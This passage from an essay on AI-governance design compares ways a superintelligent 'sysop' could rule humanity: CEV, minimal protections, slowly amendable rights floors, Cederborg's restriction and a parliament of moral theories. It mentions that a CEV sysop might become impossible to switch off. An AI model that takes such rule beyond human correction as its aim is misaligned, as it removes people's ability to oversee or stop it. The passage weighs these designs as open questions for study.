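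One could object that the AI was bound to fail these tests because they come from democratic theory, which assumes that citizens can understand their rulers. Rost replies that human institutions pass some of the tests and fail others. This shows that the tests can be used to distinguish between human institutions, but not that an AI would rule unjustly if it failed them. Rost also concedes that some failures may be due to limits in the theory rather than faults in the AI.

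A sysop that carries out CEV would do worse than Rost's limited AI. Yudkowsky expects that at some point nobody will be able to switch it off, and he thinks people would be hurt if it argued with them or even showed them its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. A minimal sysop would do better, because people can see whether anyone gets murdered without understanding how the AI prevents it, but they can't see whether a CEV sysop has extrapolated their volition correctly. Yudkowsky also hopes that CEV would give humanity a breathing space to grow up. If people became able to check the AI's reasoning, its rule might resemble that of parents, whose children can later judge how they were treated, but that defence fails if the AI's abilities grow as fast as people's.

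### A fixed floor and a slow way to change it

Designers could combine the approaches by having the sysop enforce a short list of protections everywhere, letting people choose the other rules in their own domains, and allowing humanity to amend the list slowly. The list might forbid killing, torturing or altering people without their consent, and guarantee that they can leave a domain. The libertarian 5% could then live largely as they liked, and the one-way argument would be much weaker because people could amend the list.

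The threshold for amendments is hard to set, because one high enough to stop bad changes also stops good ones. If amendments need 90% support, the selfish 80% can't strip the other 20% of their say, but any group of just over 10% can preserve a mistake for ever. The designers could let 60% of people add a protection and require 90% to remove one, but people disagree about what counts as a protection. The American Constitution of 1787 barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves, and slaveholders regarded that as protecting their property. Such mistakes would be easier to remove if each protection expired unless people renewed it, but a narrow majority could then let the ban on torture lapse.

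A long delay between votes gives people time to notice that they are about to do something terrible, but it also makes everyone who suffers under a bad rule wait longer for its repeal. With 50 years between votes, someone could spend most of their life under a rule that nearly everybody had already voted to abolish. The AI could suspend a rule after the first vote and abolish it after the second, as long as suspending it didn't expose anyone to worse harm. The design is still open to the objection that somebody must write the first list, set the thresholds and decide whether created minds have votes.

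Cederborg suggests a different restriction in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. The AI would count a preference about a person, say Steve, only if it expressed concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve approved of counting it. This would stop a 51% majority from having the AI hurt everyone else out of mild dislike. It might not stop a believer who sincerely wants to save Steve from hell by changing Steve's beliefs, since that could count as concern for Steve's well-being. The restriction also needs a rule for preferences that are only partly about Steve, such as a wish to use land he also wants.

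A rule that lets the AI act only when nobody ends up worse off would rule out every option. As Cederborg points out, whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing, somebody among billions of people will end up worse off. Any workable design therefore has to let some people lose something, and a floor of protections limits how much they can lose.

### A parliament of moral theories

Another mixed design starts from the designers' uncertainty. Bostrom (2009) proposed the parliamentary model, worked out with the philosopher Toby Ord, for a single person unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is, and the delegates bargain and vote. Bostrom called it a metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed a version with "proportional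 chances voting", in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning.

Suppose a sysop's designers are 60% confident that humanity should settle the rules together and 40% confident that individual rights come first, so they assign the two views 60 and 40 delegates. Under simple majority voting, the 60 delegates for collective choice would win everything. Under proportional chances voting, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the delegates, so both have a reason to compromise. They might agree to protect adults' minds and bodies permanently while letting humanity amend the rules about children. Suppose each side values its own scheme at 10 and its rival's at 0, and the compromise is worth 8 to the collective-choice side and 7 to the individual-rights side. Without a deal, their expected values are 6 and 4, so both should accept.

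This takes the third premise of the one-way argument seriously, because neither theory loses everything when nobody knows which is right. It also largely avoids giving spiteful people the bargaining power they have under a random-dictator baseline. Cederborg observes that when a person is torn between moral theories, hurting one theory is rarely a goal of another, but among billions of people, some will certainly want to hurt others.

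The number of delegates each moral view gets still depends on the designers' beliefs. If the designers were 95% confident in individual rights, that view would get 95 of the 100 delegates, who would have little reason to compromise about children. The designers could instead base the numbers on what all of humanity believes, but some people believe that heretics morally ought to suffer, so some delegates would represent the hatred that the parliament was supposed to keep out.
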